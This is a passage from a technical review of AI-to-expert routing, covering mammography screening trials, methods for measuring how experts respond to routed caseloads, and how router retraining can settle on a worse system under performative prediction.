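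Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to introduce what they call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-risk exams and common among high-risk exams should raise fewer false alarms in the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group. In signal detection terms, they wanted radiologists to use a higher threshold for low-risk exams and a lower one for high-risk exams.

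The results are compatible with that, but the trial cannot confirm it because the two groups differed in the scores, the marks and the number of readers at once. The marks may account for much of the gain. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI replaced one of the two readers for 55,581 women, and the radiologists saw its output only when an exam reached the consensus meeting. Detection rose by 4%. The two studies also used different software, so this comparison is only suggestive.

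The radiologists' use of the AI may also have changed during the trial. An analysis of the first 80,000 women had found 20% more cancers with AI. The figure for the whole trial was 29%, so the gain among the remaining quarter of women must have been well over 50%. Hernström and colleagues think that the radiologists were learning to use the system, and that they trusted it more after hearing the results of their recalls. However, the last quarter contained too few cancers to rule out chance.

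They did not simply obey it. They recalled only 39% of the exams in the riskiest 1%.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below 1.20, the trial's preset limit for calling the new method no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

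Those sensitivities probably make both methods look better than they are. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that screening found 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, and chance would seldom produce a difference of 65. Most of the difference must therefore be cancers in the control group that nobody had found after two years. If the control group had about 420 cancers, the sensitivity of standard reading was closer to 62%. Some of the undiscovered cancers might never have harmed anyone, though both groups had the same number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts (three).

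### Software that radiologists could choose to use

The German study PRAIM is the closest to a field test of Leibig and colleagues' simulation. It used Vara's software and the same decision-referral approach, and Leibig is one of its authors. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 women, whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists at 12 sites.

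The software tagged about 57% of exams as "normal" in the worklist, although radiologists still read them. If a radiologist judged an exam to be clear but the software had rated it among the 1.5% most suspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

The study did not assign women at random. Radiologists chose, exam by exam, whether to use the software, and some used it to read the exams it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. This left the control group with more of the suspicious exams. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the exams by reader and by the software's tag. After weighting, cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with the software and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without, a difference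 that could be due to chance.

The results depend heavily on that correction. Before it, the gain in detection was about 8%, and the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method with a placebo comparison that should have found no effect, and it gave 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This result is reassuring about large biases, but the test would not reveal a bias of several percentage points.

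The simulation and the real programme differ most clearly in how they handle alerts. In simulated decision referral, the model's verdict stands whenever it is confident. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, just under half. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the second radiologist might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also indicated cancers.

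The study's counts also show how radiologists treated the exams tagged as normal. The following figures come from dividing the published counts.

| Exams the software tagged as normal | Radiologists using the software | Radiologists not using it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

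Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may have made radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, but in these counts the radiologists using the software flagged such exams just as often. They found fewer cancers among them, 20 compared with about 27 expected at an equal rate, a difference near the limit of what chance could produce. The radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over an exam tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds for one with no tag, and faster reading might miss more. But these raw counts aren't adjusted for which radiologists read the exams, and that adjustment reversed the overall difference in recalls. In many cases, only one of the two readers had the software. Even if the loss is real, it is less than 0.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened.

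### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated leaving the exams tagged as normal unread. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The simulation reuses readings from radiologists who had the software's tags and alerts, so it reflects their response to that information but not any response to a list without the normal exams. The gap between simulated and measured results may be smaller than usual here, because some of the radiologists already read the normal exams as a separate batch.

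Researchers ran a similar test on the chest X-rays of 1,964 outpatients, 236 of whom had an abnormal finding. Radiologists read all the X-rays with and without detection software. The researchers then simulated triage by counting the half with the lowest software scores as negative, regardless of how the radiologists had read them. Sensitivity was 82.6% when radiologists read everything unaided and 83.5% in the simulation, and false alarms fell from 230 to 166. The radiologists' answers in the simulation again reflect the software's marks. The radiologists never read a list with half the X-rays removed, so the result does not show how they would have read one in which abnormal findings were up to twice as common.

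In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, published in March 2026, 31,301 women each had their mammograms assessed in two ways (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). Two radiologists read every exam in the standard way. Separately, Transpara classified the low-risk exams as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the trial's registry entry, the plan was to read only exams with scores above 7, which the researchers expected to cut the workload by more than half (*Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva).

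The workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about 30 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls, or roughly six extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Fan and colleagues estimated that European programmes treat a miss as 111 times as bad as a false alarm, and by that standard the tradeoff is good.

In a simulation with stored readings, a router that only clears women cannot raise detection or recalls, but here both rose. Koch and colleagues used the same version of the software, so their data show how far the simulated and measured results differ. Scores of 1 to 7 covered 2.7% of the cancers found at screening and 55% of the exams that a reader had flagged and a consensus meeting had cleared. Clearing those exams in a simulation therefore misses a few cancers and avoids many false alarms.

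The next table compares simulated and measured results for the three programmes. The simulated figures for the first two come from the Norwegian data, and those for PRAIM come from Leibig and colleagues' test.

| Programme | Cancers found, simulated | Cancers found, measured | False alarms, simulated | Recalls, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MASAI: one reader for scores 1–9 | −1% | +29% | – | +8% |
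| Córdoba: no reader for scores 1–7 | −3% | +15% | −55% | +15% |
| PRAIM: "normal" tags and alerts | +3% | +18% | −15% | −2.5% |

The simulated false alarms count exams that a single reader flagged, or that a meeting then cleared, while the measured ones count women called back. The countries and populations also differ. But in every row, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than simulations based on stored readings predicted, and their recalls either fell by less than the simulated false alarms did or rose.

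The Córdoba results suggest that this pattern arises at most partly because radiologists lower their thresholds when a router makes cancer almost three times as common on their list. The router removed a similar share of ordinary mammograms (62.1%) and 3D scans (65.5%), so prevalence should have risen by a similar amount for both. On ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points, while on 3D scans both stayed about level. If higher prevalence were the main cause, results for the two types of exam should have changed by similar amounts. More likely, the software's marks helped most on ordinary mammograms, where overlapping tissue hides more. Recalls on 3D scans were still higher than stored readings would predict, since the simulation would have removed any recalls among the unread exams.

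Better predictions may need stored answers from people who could see the AI's output, like those Agarwal and colleagues used for fact-checking.

An earlier simulation in Córdoba used 15,987 exams that radiologists had read as both ordinary mammograms and 3D scans. As AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes, the simulation also let the AI automatically recall women if it found their exams highly suspicious and the radiologists had not recalled them. Real programmes have left that decision to people, who dismissed about half of the alerts in PRAIM and did not recall most of the women with the highest-risk exams in MASAI. Simulations in which the AI's flags always stand therefore test a different system from the one these programmes use.

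### What the readers could see

In all three programmes, the radiologists who read the deferred exams also saw some of the model's output. MASAI showed them scores and marks, PRAIM showed them tags and alerts, and Córdoba gave them AI support on every exam they read. The measured changes therefore reflect readers' responses to both a different caseload and the model's advice. The British GEMINI study hid the AI's opinion from its routine readers, as described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. But two people still read every mammogram, and the AI could only send extra cases to a panel of senior readers, so the routine readers' caseload didn't change. None of the four studies changed readers' caseload while hiding the model's opinion from them.

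In November 2026, the British health service began recruiting 700,000 women for what Redacción Médica's *La IA afronta su mayor prueba mundial para detectar cáncer de mama* (2026) calls the world's largest test of AI in breast cancer detection. The women will have routine mammograms over the next three years.

### Where the saved time went

Raghu and colleagues assumed that experts would spend the time they save on the harder cases, but the trials offer little evidence that they do. MASAI and the Córdoba trial counted readings but did not time them. PRAIM measured time and found that radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on exams that triggered an alert, over three times as long as on untagged ones. However, the researchers could time only the radiologists who used the software. Suspicious exams may always have taken that long, and the alert itself made the radiologist look again.

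Liew (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, timed eight radiologists reporting 1,054 chest X-rays in Singapore, with and without AI. They first reported the X-rays without AI, in their usual order. Four weeks later they reported all of them again, with the urgent ones first and with software that drafted the report from its own findings. The median time per X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for those the AI rated normal, from 2 minutes to 55 seconds for urgent ones, and from 3 minutes to just under 2 minutes for critical ones.

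The radiologists saved time on every category and did not spend longer on the difficult X-rays. Some of the saving came from not having to write the report, and some perhaps from having seen the X-rays before. The study also included only 28 critical X-rays. It did not measure accuracy, so the quicker readings may have been as good as the slow ones. The radiologists deleted at least one of the software's findings in 47% of reports and added one that it had missed in 3%. That imbalance could mean that the software misses little and over-reports a lot, or that radiologists checked what the software had marked and looked less hard at the rest of the image.

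## Measuring expert accuracy on the cases that are routed

A radiologist may answer differently about the same scan depending on which other scans are on her list. Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes, the results that would follow under different conditions, only one of which occurs. Let $M_i(r)$ be the answer an expert would give on case $i$ if router $r$ chose the list, and $M_i(0)$ the answer with no router. A designer needs to know

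$$A(r)=P\big(M(r)=Y\mid r(X)=1\big),$$

which is the share of deferred cases that the expert gets right while router $r$ is running. Subtracting $P(M(0)=Y\mid r(X)=1)$ from it gives the response effect. The $r$ in $M_i(r)$ stands for the whole list, because a new router changes the other cases an expert sees even if it still defers case $i$.

### Three convenient figures

Designers usually have one of three figures to hand. The table applies them to the earlier example of 1,000 cases.

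| Figure | What it estimates | In the example | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The expert's average accuracy | $P(M(0)=Y)$ | 90% | Selection and response effects |
| Accuracy of stored readings on the cases the router would defer | $P(M(0)=Y\mid r(X)=1)$ | 76.25% | Response effect |
| Accuracy on deferred cases after deployment | $P(M(r)=Y\mid r(X)=1)$ | 73.25% | Accuracy on the same cases without the router, or with another one |

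Stored readings may not show how the expert works without a router, especially if they come from a laboratory. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers could recall as many women as they liked from a test set of 200 cases, and recalled between 18.5% and 34.0%. The rate in Australian practice is about 10% for a first screening. Like the radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the five readers had no patients waiting and no earlier images.

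Expert accuracy measured after deployment is the right figure for the present router, provided that someone eventually learns the true answer to every deferred case. But it can't show whether the router caused a change. If accuracy was 76.25% before deployment and 73.25% after, the three-point drop could be due to the new list or the time of day. A clinic that moved its deferred scans from early to late morning could see a fall in specificity like the one Mou and colleagues cite, regardless of which scans the router selected.

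### When the model has also judged the deferred cases

Palomba and colleagues' framework estimates how much deferring improves accuracy under a given router by comparing whether the expert and the model would each get a case right.

On a platform that moderates posts, both outcomes are available for every deferred post. The moderator has judged it, and the platform can run the model on it at almost no cost. Deferring a post has an effect of +1 if only the moderator was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. The average over the $n_1$ deferred posts is

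$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,r(x_i)=1}\big(\mathbf{1}\{m_i=y_i\}-\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)=y_i\}\big).$$

The gain for the whole system is this average multiplied by the share of posts deferred.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on simulated data and four real datasets. In the hate speech dataset, one method's model alone classified 87.8% of posts correctly. When it deferred 10% of posts to experts, the combined accuracy of the model and experts was 90.8%. Because the three-point gain came from a tenth of the posts, deferring raised accuracy on those posts by about 30 points. With 30% of posts deferred, the average gain per deferred post fell to 17 points, but combined accuracy rose to 93.0%. The gain per deferred case can be used to judge whether experts are useful on the cases they get, and combined accuracy to decide how many cases to send them.

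On chest X-rays, deferring 20% of images raised accuracy on those images by about 21 points. On galaxy images, a single annotator was less accurate than the model, and deferring every image would have lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Deferring 10% and 20% of the galaxy images gave estimated gains of 10 and 7 points, but Palomba and colleagues did not count these as significant because, after correcting for 665 tests, they required a p-value below 0.000075. They concluded that deferral would not improve on full automation for galaxies. That conclusion is too strong, because a test this strict will miss many real gains.

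They also split the X-ray result by sex. The gain reached 26 points for men, but was smaller and not statistically significant for women. They inferred that deferral helps male patients and not female ones. However, a significant result for one sex and not the other does not establish that the gains differ, and the system deferred only about 176 of the roughly 880 test X-rays at that setting.

### When the model's answers are missing

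Sometimes the model's answers for the deferred cases are unavailable, for instance because its owner won't disclose them to an auditor. When a hospital adds a model to an all-human process, the doctors' judgments are missing instead, for the cases the model decides. In both situations, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method that dates from a 1960 study of whether public recognition helped students win scholarships.

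Cases that score just above the router's cut-off go to the expert, and cases just below it go to the model. The two groups should otherwise be nearly alike, so a jump in accuracy at the cut-off measures the effect of deferring a borderline case. If $T$ is 1 when the final answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, $K$ is the router's score and $\kappa$ is the cut-off, the effect is

$$\tau_{RD}=\lim_{k\downarrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]-\lim_{k\uparrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k].$$

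If experts are right on 84% of cases just above the cut-off and the model is right on 76% of cases just below it, the effect of routing to experts is 8 percentage points. In practice, researchers fit a line to the cases on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

The method assumes that cases just above and just below the cut-off are comparable. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) reviews two ways to justify this. One is to assume that the average accuracy of the expert and of the model would each change smoothly with the score (continuity). The other is to assume that, within a narrow window around the cut-off, which side a case falls on is as good as random. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) distinguishes sharp designs, where the rule alone decides, from fuzzy ones, where people sometimes depart from it. Routing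 is fuzzy if staff can pull cases back from the model. Researchers then divide the jump in accuracy at the cut-off by the jump in the share of cases that reach the expert.

On the real datasets, the only clearly significant gain at the router's cut-off was a 35-point jump in accuracy for hate speech, with 10% of posts deferred. This estimate can be checked because the model's answers were available for these posts. Increasing deferral from 10% to 20% raised combined accuracy by 1.5 points, so the effect was about 15 points for posts just below the cut-off. For posts above it, the effect averaged 30 points. The true effect at the cut-off probably lies between 15 and 30 points, which makes 35 a little high. The estimate is still compatible with that range, since its p-value implies a margin of roughly 17 points either way. The margin is wide because a regression discontinuity uses only the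 cases near the cut-off, and a test set of about 5,000 posts has few of them.

Researchers can look for evidence against the continuity assumption, but they can't prove it true. Palomba and colleagues searched for jumps at false cut-offs, where who handles the case doesn't change, and checked whether the router's scores were spread smoothly around the real cut-off. The galaxy data failed both checks. Nearly all the scores were close to one value, so a tiny change in score went with a large change in accuracy.

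Palomba and colleagues warn that continuity also fails if experts put extra effort into deferred cases. The jump would then still measure what the present system gains on borderline cases, but it would combine the expert's ordinary advantage over the model with the effect of the extra effort.

### What a fixed router cannot show

Neither method compares how the same expert performs under different routers. In Palomba and colleagues' experiments, the response effect had to be zero because they used answers that annotators had given before any router existed. Their figures for 10% and 30% deferral therefore assume that moderators are equally accurate on a given post when their list is three times as long and contains a different mix of posts.

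Palomba and colleagues mention that groups of moderators might work with different cut-offs, which would allow estimates for all the scores in between. The same arrangement could be used to detect a response effect. Posts above the higher cut-off reach both groups, so if the platform assigned moderators to the groups at random, a difference in accuracy on these posts would show how the rest of the list affects moderators' judgments.

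### Randomising the mix of cases

An experimenter can also set the mix directly. In Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy study, participants given an unbalanced mix saw only 15 images of the rarer class. A single participant's accuracy on 15 images has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the study relied on many participants for precision. The researchers simulated the experiment beforehand and found that 210 people would give an 84% chance of detecting a small effect. Their analysis gave each participant and each image its own baseline, so that a careful participant or an easy image would not be mistaken for an effect of the mix.

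A version for experts could give two groups of radiologists cases that a real router deferred, with a different share of cancers in each group's list. Each radiologist should see only one mix, because thresholds carried over from one block to the next in the blood-cell experiments of Lyu and colleagues.

Test sets often change the mix of cases as a side effect. Jabbour and colleagues showed each clinician six patients with AI input, and chose three of them from cases where the model was inaccurate, to have enough such cases to analyse. In practice, clinicians would see these cases less often and might handle them differently.

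### The same cases in different lists

Anchor cases are cases with known answers that an experimenter places in more than one list to rule out a selection effect. Evans and colleagues did this with 100 mammograms.

Experts may remember a case they have already seen. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 readers judged the same images twice, at least a month apart and in a new random order. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), no reader saw a case twice. The study divided 45 cases among 15 readers, each of whom judged three cases unaided, three with one AI assistant and three with another. Every case appeared under more than one condition.

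A routing study can't switch conditions every three cases, because each condition is a whole list of cases. It could instead divide the anchors into sets A and B. Half of the experts would see set A in a routed list and set B in an ordinary one, and the other half would see the reverse. The order of the two lists would vary within each group.

Adding anchors can change the mix of cases. In the earlier screening example, the routed list contained 57 cancers among 3,000 women. Adding 50 anchor cancers would raise prevalence from 1.9% to 3.5%, which might shift the threshold under study. At one anchor cancer per 1,000 women, prevalence would stay near 2%, but including 50 anchors would take 50,000 readings.

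### Sending experts some of the confident cases

A platform can also send experts a small random sample of the cases the model would normally decide. If the model keeps 800 of 1,000 cases and the router sends 5% of those 800 to an expert, the expert judges 40 extra cases. Counting each of these 20 times and each of the 200 deferred cases once gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy on all 1,000 cases while the router is running.

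Palomba and colleagues call random deferral impractical and unethical for such systems. The objection is strong if random deferral lets a model decide cases that should go to a doctor. Randomly sending doctors some of the cases the model would otherwise decide takes expert time but leaves no patient with less human attention.

The sampling rate can also vary between experts. If one group receives 5% of the confident cases and another 25%, their lists contain 240 and 400 cases but include the same kinds of deferred case. A difference in the groups' accuracy on the deferred cases then comes from the length and mix of the list.

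### Introducing the router in steps

An expert may perform differently in the first week of receiving routed cases than in the tenth. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) model each decision as a potential outcome that depends on everything the person has been assigned so far. They study AI advice, but the same reasoning applies to routing. They define four effects, shown here with invented accuracies on a common set of anchor cases.

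| Effect | Experts compared in a given month | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Routed from the start, and never routed | 73% − 76% = −3 |
| Immediate | Routed for the first time, and never routed | 78% − 76% = +2 |
| Habituation | Routed from the start, and routed for the first time | 73% − 78% = −5 |
| Skilling | Routed until this month, and never routed | 74% − 76% = −2 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-month trial would show the 2-point gain but miss the later loss.

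Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four. Some experts always have the system, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at randomly assigned times. With five periods, the design needs at least ten experts, and their illustration uses 20.

Randomising individual decisions, a common alternative, gives a biased answer if behaviour changes steadily with exposure. Someone who has the system for a random half of their decisions gets only half the exposure of a full user, so even their assisted decisions don't show the effect of full use. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with this kind of adaptation.

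The staggered design estimates the global effect less precisely because fewer experts spend the whole trial in one condition. The paper therefore suggests a simple two-group trial when there are few experts. The staggered design also assumes that one person's assignment does not affect another's decisions. This assumption fails in breast screening when two radiologists settle disagreements in a meeting, so a trial there would have to randomise whole clinics.

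### How many cases and how many experts

Suppose a trial compares two groups and aims to detect a fall in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. For a fall from 85% to 80%, this is 7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 cases per group. The fall of 3 points in the running example, from 76.25% to 73.25%, would take about 3,300.

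The formula treats every answer as independent, but answers from the same expert tend to be alike. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers more than 400,000 women, agreement between two readers was lower when one or both had a high recall rate. If each expert judges $m$ cases, the required number of answers is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers by the same expert being right. At accuracies around 82%, a $\rho$ of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points in experts' true accuracies, and a $\rho$ of 0.05 to about 8.5 points.

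| Cases per expert | Experts per group, ρ = 0.02 | Experts per group, ρ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 36 | 63 |
| 100 | 27 | 54 |
| 200 | 23 | 50 |
| 500 | 20 | 47 |

Extra cases soon stop helping. With ten experts per group and a $\rho$ of 0.02, no number of cases would be enough, because a group's answers can never give more information than 10/0.02 = 500 independent answers.

Having each expert judge the anchors under both lists removes most of the differences between experts from the comparison. If 10% of answers changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, about 470 pairs of answers would be enough to detect the 5-point fall in accuracy, before allowing for differences in how experts respond. However, judging the anchors under one list may affect an expert's answers under the other.

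Sensitivity is harder to measure because only the positive cases count toward it. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 80% takes about 900 cancers per group. If the routed list contains 57 cancers for every 10,000 women screened, each group would need about 158,000 women, more than the entire MASAI trial enrolled.

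## Training a router when the expert responds to it

After measuring the expert's accuracy with the router running, a designer can retrain the router on the new figures. But the retrained router defers a different set of cases, the expert responds to the new cases, and the figures are out of date again. Statisticians have studied this kind of loop in general and shown when it converges and how good the result is.

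### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. In one example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write $\theta$ for the settings of a model and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. The loss that matters is the one after deployment, which they call the performative risk:

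$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The settings appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. Ordinary retraining ignores the second role. It takes the data that the last model produced and finds the best settings for them:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_k)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. For a router, the data are the cases, their true answers and the expert's answers, and only the expert's answers change with the router.

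Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 70% or 30%, depending on a visible feature, and each forecast also pulls the coin slightly towards itself. The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, which match the coin's behaviour exactly. Forecasts of 83% and 17% are a little too extreme, but they make the coin more predictable, and their average squared error is lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.1875. (The pull here is a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%.)

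Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ around its minimum. Its gradient must change at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the settings or the data change. And the data must not react too strongly, so that a change of one unit in the settings moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$. They measure that movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If

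$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round shrinks the remaining distance to it by a factor of at least $\gamma/(\varepsilon\beta)$. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining can cycle for ever. In their simplest example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained prediction alternates between 0 and 1.

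### A router that retrains itself into a worse system

The following example applies this to a router. The model's confidence is calibrated and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The expert is equally accurate on every deferred case, but that accuracy depends on the share $q$ of all cases that the router defers:

$$a(q)=0.9-0.2\,(1-q).$$

In this invented example, the expert is right on 90% of cases when they decide all of them and becomes less accurate when they decide fewer, perhaps because they lose practice. The example has no selection effect, so every change in the expert's accuracy is a response effect.

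A router that defers every case with confidence below $t$ defers a share $q=2t-1$. The model's accuracy on the rest adds $1-t^2$ to the system's, so the total is

$$q\,a+1-t^2.$$

For a fixed $a$, the best threshold is $t=a$, the optimal rule in learning to defer. A designer who has measured the expert's accuracy at 90% therefore sets $t=0.9$ and expects the system's accuracy to be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.19 = 91%. But the router now defers only 80% of cases, the expert's accuracy drops to 86%, and the system's accuracy is only 87.8%.

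The designer then retrains with the new figure of 86%, and so on.

| Round | Threshold | Share deferred | Accuracy expected | Expert's accuracy, measured | System's accuracy, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.900 | 80.0% | 91.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 0.860 | 72.0% | 88.0% | 84.4% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 0.844 | 68.8% | 86.8% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| 4 | 0.838 | 67.5% | 86.4% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
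| Limit | 0.833 | 66.7% | 86.1% | 83.3% | 86.1% |

Each retraining is expected to improve slightly on the last measured accuracy, but accuracy drops instead. As retraining continues, the expected and measured figures converge, so the system's records show no sign of a problem, even though deferring every case to the expert would give 90% accuracy.

The theorem predicts this convergence. If $m$ is 1 when the expert is right and 0 when they are wrong, the router's average error equals the average of $(t-m)^2$. For this loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both equal 2, so retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is below 1. Raising the threshold by 0.01 defers another 2% of cases and raises the expert's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. Each round therefore removes 60% of the remaining distance to 0.833.

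To see why the stable router falls short, consider deferring slightly more cases. Per unit of $q$, the system's accuracy changes by

$$a(q)-t+q\,a'(q),$$

where $a'(q)$ is the rate at which the expert's accuracy rises with $q$, here 0.2. The difference $a(q)-t$ is the gain on the newly deferred cases, where the expert replaces a model with confidence $t$. The term $q\,a'(q)$ is the gain on the cases that the router was already deferring, because the expert has become more accurate on all of them. Retraining brings the difference to zero and ignores the rest.

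At the stable router, deferring 10 more cases in 1,000 gains almost nothing on those 10, but it raises the expert's accuracy on the 667 already deferred by 0.2 points, or 1.3 more correct answers. The net gain per additional case is still positive when the router defers everything. At that point, replacing a model that is almost certainly right with the expert loses 0.1 correct answers per case, but the expert's higher accuracy on the other cases gains 0.2.

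### A cost per deferral

A system that defers every case does no routing and needs no model. But expert time costs something, and with a cost per deferral it is usually best to defer only some cases. Let $c$ be the cost of one deferral as a fraction of the cost of an error, so that with $c=0.1$, ten deferrals are as bad as one error. The table compares the stable router with the best one, and its accuracy figures are net of deferral costs.

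| Cost per deferral | Stable router defers | Net accuracy | Best router defers | Net accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% | 86.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 81.3% | 100% | 85.0% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 77.8% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 0.15 | 17% | 75.7% | 50% | 76.3% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 75.0% | 0% | 75.0% |

When the deferral cost is above 0.1, the best router defers only some of the cases, and the stable router defers a third as many. The loss from retraining shrinks as this cost rises, because the best system relies less on the expert.

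A fixed limit on deferrals can remove the loss altogether. If the expert has time for only half of the cases, and the stable router and the best router would both defer more than that without the limit, then both defer the least confident half. The expert's response to the number of deferred cases then lowers accuracy but doesn't change which router is best, though a response to the mix of cases could still change it.

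### Stronger and opposite responses

Retraining can do much more harm if the expert's accuracy depends more steeply on the share of cases they receive. Suppose the expert is again right on 90% of cases when they decide all of them, but only guesses when hardly any reach them, so $a(q)=0.5+0.4q$. Repeated retraining lowers a threshold of 0.9 to 0.82, then 0.756, and eventually to 0.5. The model then decides everything, with 75% accuracy, the lowest any threshold gives.

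Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, so the convergence condition still holds. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, which is between 0.5 and 1 in the router example. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal settings must be close if the data react weakly, but their bound is loose here. For the first router, it allows the stable and optimal thresholds to differ by up to 0.4 in a range only 0.5 wide, while the actual difference was 0.17.

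If a long list tires the expert, retraining errs in the other direction and defers too many cases. Suppose the expert's accuracy is 90% on a very short list and 70% when the expert decides every case. If the designer starts from the measured 70%, retraining moves the threshold from 0.70 to 0.82 to 0.77, and it eventually settles at 0.786. The router then defers 57% of cases, and overall accuracy is 83.2%. Deferring 44% would give 83.9%, because each extra deferral slightly lowers the expert's accuracy on all the others.

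This theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. That assumption fails while experts are still getting used to a router, so retraining too early would use figures that are about to change.

### Experts who change with time

Recent methods for experts whose accuracy changes differ in whether the simulated expert reacts to the router. Mou and colleagues model an expert whose accuracy drifts over time. They use a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, and give it the current image and whether the expert was right on the last deferred case. Training minimises the system loss summed over the time steps of a session. The optimal rule is the usual comparison between the expert and the model, except that it also depends on the time step.

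They tested it on small photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators over 50 steps. A router that did not account for time reached 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9%, while theirs reached 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with 200 answers per annotator the smallest gain could be due to chance.

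Most of the gain came from learning when in the session the expert's accuracy tends to drop. Withholding all feedback about the expert's correctness lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added at most about 0.6 points in the reported cases.

For chest X-rays, they gave the expert a radiologist's pattern of fatigue over a working week. The system's area under the ROC curve, averaged over 14 findings, rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for general patients and from 0.77 to 0.81 for emergency patients. They exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so real gains would probably be smaller.

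None of these experts reacts to the router, and the real annotators had labelled every image. If a real expert did get worse because the list was shorter, the router would receive more wrong answers and defer less. The same thing happens in the example through retraining, but here it would happen within a session. The router would not account for the fact that deferring more might restore the expert's accuracy.

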